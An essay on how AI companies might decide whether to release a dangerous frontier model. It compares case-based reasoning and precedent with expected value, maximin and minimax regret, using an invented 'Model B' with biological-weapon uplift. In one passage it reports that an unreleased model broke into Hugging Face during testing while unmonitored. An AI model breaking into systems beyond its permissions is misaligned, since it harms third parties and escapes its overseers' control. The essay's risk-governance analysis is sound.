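# Case-based reasoning and explicit decision theory in frontier AI risk decisions

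## What are the two ways of deciding about a dangerous AI model?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. For each model, the company building it decides whether to continue training, and then whether to release it to everyone, restrict it to chosen users or withhold it. Some of these models can help people make weapons or break into computer networks, so a bad decision may hurt people who had no part in it.

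Case-based reasoning and explicit decision theory are two established ways of deciding about a dangerous AI model. Case-based reasoning means deciding a new case by comparing it with cases already decided, as judges and hospital ethics committees do. Explicit decision theory means listing the options, the possible states of the world, their probabilities and the values at stake, then choosing by a stated rule. The best-known rule is to take the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

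Suppose a company has just finished training an AI model called B. Its last model, A, has been on general sale for eight months with filters that block most questions about dangerous biology, and nobody has traced an attack to it. B is somewhat more capable. In tests, people with an undergraduate science degree got further in planning work with a dangerous pathogen when they used B than when they used A, although the testers disagree about how much further, and about whether a plan that is good on paper would work in a laboratory. B is also better at ordinary medical research, which is a reason to release it. The company can release B with A's filters, restrict it to vetted laboratories, or withhold it. Real companies face the same choice. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, paused general release of its new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, as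 Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

Someone who reasons from cases starts with past decisions. One is the release of Model A with filters, which has led to no known harm. Suppose the company also once gave a specialised biology model only to vetted laboratories, because the model could tell an untrained person why an experiment had failed. The reasoner then asks whether B is more like A or the biology model. Like A, B is a general assistant, and it would have the same filters. But the company restricted the biology model because it supplied skill that an attacker would otherwise lack, and B seems to supply some of that skill too. If the reasoner thinks this feature matters most, they will decide to restrict B as well. This method requires a stock of past cases, some confidence that they were decided correctly, and a sense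 of which similarities matter, but no estimates of probability.

Learning to judge which cases are alike takes work. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, collected cases about how a chatbot should answer people who want legal advice (a question about a model's behaviour, not its release). They held six workshops with 20 legal experts to find out which features of a request mattered, such as whether a product's users included children. Anyone comparing B with earlier models needs a similar list of features for pathogens.

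Someone using expected value instead estimates the probability and value of each important outcome under each option. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing B adds a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone uses it in the coming year for an attack that kills 100,000 people, or 10 expected deaths. Restricting B adds a 1 in 100,000 chance, or one expected death. Faster medical research saves 30 lives if the company releases B and 25 if only vetted laboratories get it. The expected net number of lives saved is then 20 for release, 24 for restriction and zero for withholding, so restriction is again the best choice. If the first probability were 1 in 20,000, release would save a net 25 lives and become the best choice, but the company's tests could not distinguish 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 20,000.

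The probabilities also depend on the option chosen, not only on the model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that developers can change the risk by how they build and test AI, and so rejects the picture of it as a throw of dice with a fixed chance of disaster. The spreadsheet therefore needs a separate row for "release B with better filters", because careful estimates elsewhere can't make up for leaving that option out.

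### The fixed rule

Many companies have written down a third approach, a rule of the form "if a model can do this, then do that before releasing it". The "if" part is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. One of the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) fits Model B closely. A model reaches it when it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that it will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use the model or steal it.

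A company that follows a rule like this tests B and acts on whether B is over the line. It does not look up the old biology model or count the lives that medical research might save. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes two thresholds that companies typically apply in sequence. Companies first ask whether the model's abilities could enable extreme harm if it were released without additional safeguards. If so, they ask whether the model with its safeguards is safe enough to deploy or to train further.

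People care about the level of risk, but the threshold is set at a capability instead, mostly because that is easier. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), capabilities are currently easier to measure than risk is to quantify, and they are more directly linked to hazards than the amount of computing power used to train a model. But a capability threshold used alone may miss how people will use the system after its release.

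Applying the rule still takes judgement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the company decides whether a model has reached a threshold using test results, but also "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". It adds that OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having reached a threshold because it could not rule this out. Under that practice, the disagreement among B's testers might be enough to treat B the same way.

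A company's finding also depends on its baseline. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices in biology and chemistry with the tools available in 2021. For its threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets misuse thresholds against a baseline without generative AI. Model B adds a little compared with Model A but a good deal more compared with what a novice had in 2021, so two companies with the same test results but different baselines could reach different findings.

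A company that follows a fixed threshold may have set it by calculation or by reasoning from cases, and outsiders can't tell which from the wording. To calculate it, the company might choose the largest acceptable chance of a mass-casualty attack, then work back to the level of ability that would produce it. To reason from cases, it might study past attempts at biological attack, notice that the attackers failed because they lacked laboratory skill, and draw the line where a model supplies that skill. Google says its staff trace the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and set the threshold at the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to get there. This resembles the first step of a decision analysis, listing the outcomes, but it doesn't include probabilities, so it is not quite either method. Other companies have told outsiders less. *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation*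 (2025), from the advocacy group the Future of Life Institute, found that Anthropic had not explained how it defined the thresholds in its policy of the time, and quoted the company as "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold".

### Frontier safety frameworks and the people who decide

Companies set out such rules in a frontier safety framework, a written policy for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk from their most capable models. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. The first such framework appeared in September 2023. Sixteen companies promised to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined them later. By December 2025, twelve had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR found capability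 thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting a release in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight.

The early frameworks came closest to a pure if-then rule. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's original policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic changed this policy in February 2026 and now separates what it will do on its own from what it recommends to the whole industry, arguing that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. It also publishes periodic reports that must explain whether and why the benefits of its models justify their risks.

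That is a weighing of costs and benefits, and the other frameworks also show traces of both methods. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for several kinds of risk. When Google judges whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable, it may consider how often related incidents have happened and what rival models already offer. Looking at rivals helps it estimate marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to a stated baseline, such as the models already available. A framework can therefore start with a threshold and then use a much looser method. For Model B, the company would use the threshold to decide whether it has to stop and think, and the looser method to decide what to do next.

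At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the decision on a model like B starts with people who work for the company that wants to sell it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. If an argument from marginal risk plays a major role, they also need explicit approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to oversee the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Google leaves approval to "the appropriate governance function".

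### Safety cases are something else

These frameworks often mention a "safety case", which is a structured argument, with evidence, that one system is safe enough for one use. "Case" here means an argument, like a lawyer's case in court, rather than a past situation that somebody has decided, as in case-based reasoning. A safety case need not rely on precedent, so one for Model B need not mention Model A. The argument might be that releasing B would add very little to the chance of an attack. It could be supported by tests in which skilled people tried and failed to get round the filters, and by evidence that B's advice stops short of the hardest laboratory steps. Google requires a safety case to release a model that has reached what it calls a Critical Capability Level.

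A safety case is a format for an argument, and it can use case-based reasoning, explicit decision theory, or both. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses this kind of structure to argue about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. One of its numbered claims is that experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that severe, hidden and pervasive misalignment is unlikely in the current ones, which is reasoning from cases. Another is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, which uses the vocabulary of expected value.

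### Two tests for the methods

The practical worries in choosing between these methods for frontier AI are whether the method works for new capabilities and whether people can skew it toward an answer they already want.

Model B is only mildly novel, since it does more of what A did. Suppose its successor, C, can run experiments in a remote laboratory without help. The record then has no similar case, and the spreadsheet has no history for estimating a probability and perhaps no column for the outcome that matters. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* makes a similar distinction. It rates a capability "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented ones. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, the company gave a model the "Critical" rating for the first time, for its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws.

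A method copes well with C if the people using it notice that C is unfamiliar and still get some guidance about what to do. It copes badly if they treat C like B and carry on. Something similar happened at OpenAI in 2026, when an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that monitoring was not running on the model because, by the chief scientist's account, the company had underestimated what it could do. A method also copes badly with novelty if it would have led the company to block A and every other modest improvement. This error is less dramatic and easier to forget, but a good answer has to count it too.

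Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence or choosing arguments to reach a conclusion one already wants. The person may sincerely believe every step, so it is not the same as lying. Suppose the company has spent heavily on B and a rival is about to launch something similar. An executive who wants B released can choose A as the comparison and forget the biology model. The same executive can enter 1 in 20,000 in the spreadsheet or, under a fixed rule, read the disputed tests as putting B just below the threshold. None of these choices is obviously absurd, and a colleague who wants B withheld can make the opposite ones.

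A determined person can bend all three toward the verdict they want, so the more useful questions are how far they can move it and whether a critic with the same documents could find where they did so. The best evidence would come from giving the same file on B to two groups with opposite stakes and comparing their decisions. Reputation is much weaker evidence. Casuistry, the moral version of case-based reasoning, has long had a bad reputation, and Feng and colleagues note that modern scholars rejected it for its potentially manipulative qualities. That is a reason to examine arguments from cases closely, but it does not show that a spreadsheet is any harder to bend.

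## How does reasoning from cases reach a verdict?

Anyone who compares Model B with the old biology model has to explain why that comparison matters more than the one with Model A. Moral theologians and judges have long had procedures for this, and logicians and economists have more recently modeled such procedures formally.

### Casuistry

In *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), the bioethicist Albert Jonsen and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin reconstructed the method that Catholic theologians used in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and argued for reviving it. In their view, moral understanding rests mainly on paradigm cases, whose right answer everybody accepts. Even a small child can recognise a plain example of cruelty or kindness without a theory of cruelty.

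A casuist begins by sorting cases into families and arranging each family by distance from its paradigm. The paradigm of wrongful killing is an unprovoked attack on an innocent person. Killing an attacker to save your own life is some distance from it, followed by killing to protect someone else, to protect property, and to defend your honour (where Pascal thought some casuists had become scandalously lax). The paradigm creates a presumption, in this family that killing is wrong, which decides any case without unusual features.

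The casuist then looks for unusual features by asking who acted, toward whom, by what means, when and why. In an old example, a borrower should return a sword unless its owner has gone mad and wants it back to hurt someone. The madness defeats the presumption that borrowed things should be returned, but the presumption still applies to other borrowers.

The casuist's confidence in a verdict depends on how close the case is to the paradigm. They are certain about close cases, but about more distant ones they may claim at most that an opinion is "probable". The theologians used this word to mean that good arguments or respected authorities supported the opinion, not to make a claim about frequencies, so two opposite opinions could both be probable.

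Model B lies between two paradigm cases: releasing a spelling checker, which is clearly fine, and publishing complete instructions for making smallpox, which is clearly wrong. The smallpox case creates a presumption against giving strangers the skills they need for a mass-casualty weapon. A casuist would ask whether B's circumstances defeat that presumption, considering how good the filters are, how much of the advice is already in textbooks, and whether a plan made with B's help would work in a laboratory. The answer might be that the company should probably restrict B, in the old sense of "probably", and a colleague could reasonably defend release.

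Jonsen and Toulmin expect reasoning from cases to be difficult when a paradigm case fits the new case only ambiguously, or when two paradigms support opposite verdicts. More rarely, new facts undermine a paradigm itself.

### A committee that agreed on cases

Jonsen and Toulmin's best evidence comes from the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research, where Jonsen was a commissioner and Toulmin was on the staff. The US Congress created the commission in 1974, largely because of well-publicised abuses of people in medical experiments, according to the National Academies. Five of the eleven commissioners were scientists, and the others included lawyers and theologians. They had to say when researchers could experiment on groups such as children and prisoners.

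The commissioners held different religious and philosophical views, but Jonsen and Toulmin report that the group mostly agreed about particular kinds of experiment. The commissioners compared hard cases with easier ones, for instance research on young children with research on adults who could consent. They appealed to different principles to explain their verdicts, and could not agree on "why they agreed about it".

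In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that people in legal disputes often agree on a result and on a fairly narrow reason for it, while leaving the deeper principle open. If they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. Sunstein thinks this helps keep a divided society stable and is a way for people to show each other respect.

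The Commission is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the account comes from two participants who were defending the method, and nobody ran a second commission that argued from principles alone. The commissioners also used principles. Their Belmont Report set out three (respect for persons, beneficence and justice) as the basis of their recommendations. The philosopher Tom Beauchamp, a leading defender of principles in medical ethics, points out that the Commission had struggled with them since 1974. The three are broad enough for people with very different philosophies to accept, so the commissioners could agree on them while disagreeing about deeper principles.

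I expect something similar on a company's board. Even if one member wants to maximise expected value and another thinks some risks are impermissible, both might vote to restrict B. But agreement among eleven commissioners doesn't prove they were right, and they had decades of medical research to draw on, including experiments that almost everyone had come to condemn.

### What judges add

A court's past decisions have an authority that a casuist's examples lack. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares judges with AI systems, which some researchers have tried to guide with decided cases. Caputo cites the legal scholar Patrick Atiyah's point that precedent sometimes makes judges follow decisions they disagree with. A casuist, however, can stop using an example after coming to think it was wrongly decided.

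A judge first looks for the earlier case's holding, the point of law the court needed to reach its result. If the new case falls under the holding, the judge normally follows it. The judge can also distinguish the earlier case by pointing to a relevant difference, which leaves it in force for other disputes. Some courts can overrule a precedent, which removes its authority. The US Supreme Court overruled *Roe v. Wade*, its 1973 abortion decision, in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022). The majority called following precedent a norm but not an "inexorable command", while the dissenters accused the majority of abandoning the doctrine of precedent.

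Legal rules can change considerably even when no court overrules a precedent. Edward Levi's *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1949) traces a line of cases about dangerous products. In 1852 New York's highest court decided a case against a dealer who had labelled a jar of belladonna, a poison, as extract of dandelion. It reached a woman through a pharmacist and made her ill. Sellers usually owed a duty of care only to their own customers, but the court held the dealer liable because a mislabelled poison puts life in imminent danger.

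Later judges had to decide what else was like a mislabelled poison, and, as Levi put it, "the rules change as the rules are applied". They rejected the comparison for a saw's balance wheel that broke apart in use and a steam boiler that exploded, but accepted it for a badly built scaffold. In 1916, the same court held the carmaker Buick liable to a driver whose car, bought from a dealer, had a defective wheel. The test was now whether a product would endanger life if its maker was careless, which covered a large share of manufactured goods.

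This process eventually gave the law a sensible principle that nobody had stated at the start, but it took 64 years. In that time, courts decided that a scaffold was more like poison than an exploding boiler was. A company that releases a new model every few months doesn't have that long, and its mistakes in the meantime could be worse.

Sunstein breaks the reasoning into five steps in *Analogical Reasoning* (2021). The earlier case has certain features, and the new case shares some of them. The law treated the earlier case in a certain way. While comparing the two cases, the judge finds a principle that explains why. The new case falls under the same principle, so the judge treats it the same way. Finding the principle is the hardest step. In the Model B case, more than one principle explains why the company restricted the biology model. One is "do not give unvetted people the skill to fix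 a failed experiment with a pathogen", which supports restricting Model B. Another is "do not give unvetted people specialised biology tools", which does not, because Model B is a general assistant.

Companies also have no higher court to make their precedents binding. A company can depart from its last release decision without announcing that it has overruled anything, so its past cases have only as much authority as it chooses to give them.

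### When a precedent leaves no choice

If a precedent lays down a rule, distinguishing is puzzling, because a court that can rewrite a rule whenever it dislikes the result doesn't seem bound by it. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz answered that a later court may only narrow the rule by adding conditions, and that the narrowed rule must still produce the original result in the original case. In *Do precedents create rules?*, Grant Lamond argues instead that a precedent is a decision about the balance of reasons in one case, and that later courts must treat that decision as correct.

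The philosopher John Horty turned Lamond's idea into a formal model and proved that it permits the same decisions as Raz's conditions. *AA-RM Wrestling* (Rigoni 2021) gives a fairly non-technical account of the model. Each past case consists of the factors favouring one side, the factors favouring the other, the outcome, and a rule. The rule picks out some of the winning side's factors, and when those are present, that side wins by default, though there can be exceptions. The decision also ranks the reasons, so that those named in the rule outweigh everything on the losing side. Later decisions may add to this ranking but may not contradict it.

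Take the biology model again, and suppose that it had strong filters. Call the fact that it helped novices with pathogens N, and the strong filters F. N favours restriction and F favours release. The company restricted the model and gave N as its reason, so the record now contains one ranking:

{N} > {F}

A new model has N, F and W, a known weakness in its filters. To release it, the company would have to hold that F outweighs N and W together. But N alone outweighed F in the record, and W is a further reason to restrict. Release would contradict the record, so the company must restrict the new model.

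Now consider a model with N, F and a new factor in favour of release, V (public health agencies need the model to track an outbreak). The company may distinguish the precedent by deciding that F and V together outweigh N. This contradicts no earlier decision, because none has ranked F and V together against N. The precedent also permits the company to restrict the model. Either choice adds a new ranking to the record, which limits the next decision.

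The reason a company records for a decision can matter as much as the decision itself. Suppose the biology model was also easy to steal, which was another reason to restrict it, but the company cited only N. A later model has N and F but is hard to steal. In Horty's model, the company must restrict it, because it has already said that N alone outweighs F. *AI & Law models of case-based reasoning and their applications* (Prakken, 2025) also describes a simpler model, the result model, which ignores the stated reason. It forces the same decision only if every difference between the cases makes the new one at least as strong a case for that decision. The new AI model lacks one of the original reasons for restriction, so the company is free to release it.

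Rigoni notes that the model takes its factors from the opinions in past cases but doesn't specify how to find them. Model B's testers disagree about how much it helps novices, so the presence of N is itself in dispute. Prakken describes a version that replaces yes-or-no factors with scales, which helps a little. Suppose the biology model in the old case got novices through six of ten laboratory steps. That case forces a restriction on B if B gets them through seven and is no safer in any other respect, but not if B gets them through only five.

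People can also argue about whether a difference is important. In a program for trade-secret disputes that Prakken describes, one side might object that the defendant in the precedent had agreed not to disclose the secret, while the defendant in the new case had not. The other side can reply that the owner took security measures, which also show an effort to keep the information secret. Someone could play down a difference between B and the biology model in the same way. If B can't explain why an experiment failed but writes such clear instructions that fewer experiments fail, they could argue that either ability makes up for a novice's lack of skill.

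Prakken reports an experiment that applied strict rules like these to decisions by the Dutch driving licence office on whether people were fit to drive. It used 15,843 cases with 123 scales, taking 80% of them as precedents and the rest as tests. When binding precedent settled a test case, all three versions of the program followed it. When it did not, one version always answered "fit" and was right 70% of the time overall, another always answered "unfit" and was right 64% of the time, and a third copied the most similar past case and was right 91% of the time.

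These scores imply that binding precedent settled only between about a third and a half of the test cases, even with more than 12,000 precedents. An unsettled case is scored as correct under exactly one of the two fixed answers, and no more than 9% of all the cases can have been settled wrongly. A company with a dozen past releases can expect to be bound much less often.

Copying the most similar case, without testing whether it was binding, scored 92%. So similarity can be a very good guide when there are thousands of cases and somebody has already chosen what to measure. Prakken cautions that accurate predictions support a model of legal reasoning only if people and the system use the same knowledge in the same way.

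### Giving the cases a score

Reasoning from cases can also use numbers. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995), in *Case-Based Decision Theory*, proposed a formula that chooses an act by its record in similar situations. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler are economic theorists, and they developed the idea in a book, *A Theory of Case-Based Decisions*. One of its examples is President Clinton's decision about whether to intervene in Bosnia. Supporters of sending troops pointed to the Gulf War and opponents to Vietnam. The formula weighs each earlier war by how similar it is to the new one and by how well it turned out:

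U(a) = sum of s(p, q) × u(r), over the remembered cases in which someone chose act a

Here p is the present problem, q is a past one, and r is the result of choosing a in that past problem. The similarity s runs from 0 to 1. The value u is positive for a result the decision-maker wants to repeat and negative for one they want to avoid.

Here is how it might work for Model B. The numbers are invented, and the third case is an older model that the company withdrew after users bypassed its filters.

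| Remembered case | What the company did | Similarity to B | Value of result | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Released with filters | 0.8 | +6 | +4.8 |
| Biology model | Restricted to vetted laboratories | 0.6 | +4 | +2.4 |
| Withdrawn model | Released with filters | 0.5 | −10 | −5.0 |

Release scores 4.8 − 5.0 = −0.2, restriction scores 2.4, and withholding scores zero because the company has never tried it, so restriction wins. Release would win if the similarity between B and the withdrawn model were below 0.24 instead of 0.5. Two executives who disagree about the verdict can now argue about that number, and perhaps check whether the trick that defeated the old filters works on the new ones.

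The formula oddly adds up results, so repetition affects the score. Five more uneventful releases of minor models, each with a similarity of 0.3 and a value of +6, would add 9 points and bring the score for release to 8.8. The company would then release B mainly because it had often released models before. Gilboa and Schmeidler also discuss a version that divides each act's score by the total similarity of its cases. Under that version, release scores about 3.1 and restriction 4, so the company would still choose restriction.

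The verdict also depends on the zero point of the value scale, which Gilboa and Schmeidler call the aspiration level. It is the result a decision-maker regards as just good enough. In the three-case table, raising it by 5 changes the values to +1, −1 and −15. Release then scores −6.7 and restriction −0.6, so withholding wins with a score of zero, even though the company remembers the same cases. In expected value, by contrast, adding the same amount to every outcome's value never changes which option is best.

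It is also strange to give withholding a model a score of zero just because nobody has done it. Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Act similarity in case-based decision theory* (1997) extends the theory so that an act can be evaluated using the results of similar acts. Someone who has never lived in a particular apartment may still know the neighbourhood from living in another one nearby. Similarly, a company that has never withheld a model might learn something about withholding from having delayed one.

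The formula looks like expected value, but the similarity weights are not probabilities and need not add up to 1. It scores each option using only the results that occurred when somebody chose it. It therefore needs no list of possible futures, but it gives no weight to a catastrophe that has never happened unless someone adds an imagined case. Gilboa and Schmeidler allow such cases. They present the theory as a complement to expected value and think it suits problems in which the possible states are neither given nor easy to construct.

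Both methods can therefore use explicit numbers. A company could publish the cases it remembers and the similarities and values it assigns to them, just as it could publish its probabilities, though it would still need a basis for the similarities.

### Like in what respect?

Any two AI models are alike and different in countless ways. Critics argue that you need a principle to say which similarities matter, and that once you have the principle you no longer need the cases. The bioethicist John Arras, whose essays are collected in *Methods in Bioethics* (2017), raised this objection to the revival of casuistry. In law, the critique *Bad Beginnings* calls Sunstein's account "spare and conclusory" because it holds that we just grasp which cases are alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* raises the more basic question of why the similarity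 of two situations is a reason to treat them the same way.

Many lawyers would reply that they first see a relevant similarity between the old facts and the new ones, and find the principle afterwards. *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience* describes this as the core of the traditional view. An experienced judge may well be good at spotting such similarities. But people usually acquire this skill by making many judgements and finding out which were mistaken, and nobody has yet had much practice of that kind with dangerous AI models.

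A better reply comes from reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's name for adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. Feng and colleagues note that Sunstein draws on this idea for law. Suppose the company adopts the principle "restrict any model that teaches novices laboratory skills". This would also restrict a chatbot that helps teenagers with school chemistry, which seems absurd. Because the company is surer about the chatbot than about the principle, it narrows the principle to skills that an attacker needs and could not easily get elsewhere, then applies the new version to B. If it were surer of the principle, it would change its judgement about the chatbot instead.

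I think this answers the charge that cases contribute nothing, since the chatbot case revealed the flaw in the principle. It does concede that reasoning from cases needs principles, but few defenders of casuistry need to deny that. It doesn't answer Arras's other worry, that if everyone's confident judgements share a blind spot, adjusting principles to fit them will preserve it. Two careful people can also start from different judgements and end up with different but equally consistent principles.

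### One memorable case

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer raised another problem in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006). Judges deciding one dispute often make rules for thousands of future ones. The facts in front of them are vivid, and they can easily assume that those facts are typical. A company that writes its release policy in the week after a break-in by one of its models may produce good rules about break-ins but give little thought to biological risks.

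Defenders of the common law can say that if the first case was unusual, judges will distinguish it when more ordinary cases arrive, as Horty's model allows. Legislators face the same problem, because they often pass laws after a scandal, and their laws can be harder to narrow. A single case also supplies details that someone drafting a rule in the abstract would not have thought of.

That repair depends on a steady supply of ordinary cases, which courts have and AI companies mostly lack. A company makes a few major release decisions a year, and each model differs from the last. If its first serious precedent is a freak accident or a release that went well by luck, the company may wait years for enough other cases to correct the impression.

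## How do expected value and maximin reach a verdict?

A company with too few past cases to guide its decision can still make a table with its options in the rows, the possible states of the world (facts its choice does not change) in the columns, and a value in each cell. Some decision rules also need a probability for each state.

Suppose Model B is either safe or dangerous. If it is dangerous, attackers can get past the filters and use it for a mass-casualty attack. The company doesn't know which it is, and releasing or withholding B won't change whether it is dangerous, only how much that matters. Releasing a safe B has an invented value of 100 points, and releasing a dangerous one has a value of −10,000.

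| Option | B is safe | B is dangerous | Expected value at a 0.1% chance of danger | Worst outcome | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 100 | −10,000 | 89.9 | −10,000 | 10,000 |
| Restricted release | 60 | −80 | 59.9 | −80 | 80 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

As a formula, the expected value of an option is:

EV(a) = sum over all states s of p(s) × v(a, s)

Here a is an option, p(s) is the probability of state s, and v(a, s) is the value of choosing a when s is true. With a 0.1% chance of danger, releasing B has an expected value of 0.999 × 100 − 0.001 × 10,000 = 89.9. This is the highest of any option, so the company releases B.

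Maximin does without the probabilities. The company finds the worst value in each row and takes the option whose worst value is highest:

choose the a with the largest value of [min over s of v(a, s)]

The worst values are −10,000, −80 and 0, so the company withholds B. The rule goes back to the statistician Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). Wald was thinking of people who must decide how many observations to make and then which hypothesis to accept. He suggested minimizing the greatest expected loss, which is maximin with gains turned into losses. He thought this seemed reasonable when the prior probabilities were unknown or did not exist. Maximin has since spread to many other disciplines (Sniedovich, *Wald's Mighty Maximin*).

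Minimax regret compares each option with the best the company could have done if it had known the true state:

r(a, s) = [highest v(b, s) of any option b] − v(a, s)

choose the a with the smallest value of [max over s of r(a, s)]

If B is safe, the best choice is release, so restriction falls short by 40 and withholding by 100. If B is dangerous, the best choice is withholding, and restriction falls short by 80. Restriction's largest shortfall, or regret, is therefore 80, which is smaller than the largest regret of either other option, so the company restricts B. Savage (1972) set out this version of the rule in *Foundations of Statistics* and preferred to call the shortfall a "loss" because he found "regret" too "charged with emotion".

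Only the expected-value verdict depends on the probability, p. Release and restriction have equal expected value when 100(1 − p) − 10,000p = 60(1 − p) − 80p, which makes p about 0.40%. A company maximizing expected value would release B below that probability, restrict it between there and about 43%, and withhold it above 43%. A company using maximin would withhold B even if p were one in a billion.

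Minimax regret can behave oddly, although it looks like a sensible compromise here. Suppose the company has a fourth option, to withhold B but use it internally to design vaccines. This is worth −50 if B is safe, because it is expensive, and 30 if B is dangerous. Restriction's greatest regret rises to 110 while withholding's stays at 100, so the company now withholds B instead of restricting it. Adding the vaccine option reverses that choice even though nobody would choose the vaccine option itself, which has a greatest regret of 150.

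Savage also let the decision-maker choose between options at random. In the original table, choosing restriction with probability 5/7 and withholding with probability 2/7 reduces the greatest expected regret the most, from 80 to about 57. A company would probably struggle to explain a random choice to the public.

He did not think anyone could defend the rule in every case. He gave the example of an even-money bet that internal combustion engines would be obsolete in American cars by 1970. Under minimax regret, you should toss a coin to decide whether to take the bet, though he expected his readers to think that betting against obsolescence was a very sound investment. He found the rule acceptable when the most you can lose by following it is small compared with what you might lose otherwise, and when the states that bring the larger losses are not so unlikely as to be almost incredible.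 The table for Model B easily meets the first condition (80 against 10,000). Whether it meets the second depends on how the company interprets its test results.

### Reasons to use expected value

Over many similar decisions, choosing by expected value almost always leaves you better off. *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak 2019) compares a coin toss that pays ten dollars or nothing with a sure four dollars. People might reasonably disagree about which to take if the choice comes only once. Over a long series, the tosses average very close to five dollars each, so nearly everyone should take them.

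This argument is weak for Model B. If each release carries an independent 0.1% chance of disaster, a company would have to release many thousands of such models before its average result was reliably close to 89.9. A company that releases fifty has about a 5% chance of at least one disaster. If a disaster destroys the company, or much more than the company, there will be no later releases to make up for it.

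Another argument, from consistency, applies even to a single decision. *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (Harsanyi, 1975) gives two of the postulates behind it. If you prefer release to restriction and restriction to withholding, you should prefer release to withholding. You should also prefer a given chance of a better prize to the same chance of a worse one. Together with a few more technical postulates, these imply that anyone who obeys them all acts as if they assigned a probability to every state and maximised expected utility. Utility here means how much the person values an outcome, measured by the risks they would take to get it.

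The proof does not determine what scores a board should assign to outcomes. A board that scores a catastrophe at −1,000,000 is as consistent as one that scores it at −10,000, but it would switch from release to restriction at a catastrophe probability of 0.004% instead of 0.40%. An extremely cautious person can therefore still follow expected value. However, two boards can both satisfy the postulates and still disagree about B, and the theory cannot resolve their disagreement.

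Buchak thinks the standard theory also leaves out people's attitudes to risk. In her alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, people may give worse outcomes more weight than their probability alone would justify. For an option with two outcomes, the formula is:

REU(a) = worse value + r(p) × (better value − worse value)

where p is the probability of the better outcome and r is a function that describes the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might use r(p) = p², which would lower the score for releasing B from 89.9 to 79.8 and move the switch to restriction from 0.40% to 0.20%. If r is zero for every probability short of certainty, only the worse value counts, and the rule becomes maximin. There is a lot of room between the two.

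According to Buchak, a person choosing for themselves may pick any reasonable r, but someone choosing for people whose attitudes they don't know should assume those people are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. She applies this to climate policy and future generations. Her argument seems to apply to an AI company too, since most of the people a dangerous B might kill have never been asked what risks they would accept. A later paper, *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), argues that this kind of caution supports precautionary policies better than an aversion to unknown probabilities does.

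### When maximin is reasonable

The best-known use of maximin is in political philosophy. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know what their place in it would be. He noticed that his own principles were the ones you would choose if your enemy were going to assign your place.

Rawls wrote that maximin is "not, in general, a suitable guide for choices under uncertainty". It becomes plausible when people have no reliable knowledge of the probabilities, care very little about gaining more than the minimum they can guarantee themselves, and have other options that could lead to outcomes they could hardly accept. The case is strongest when all three conditions hold to a high degree.

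Model B only partly meets Rawls's conditions. The company has no secure probability, and −10,000 is hard to accept. But withholding B guarantees only zero, and most people would care about the 60 or 100 points forgone, especially if they represent patients who get a treatment sooner. And −80 is not obviously intolerable. So Rawls's conditions give the company a fairly good argument against full release, but a poor one for withholding B when it could restrict the model instead.

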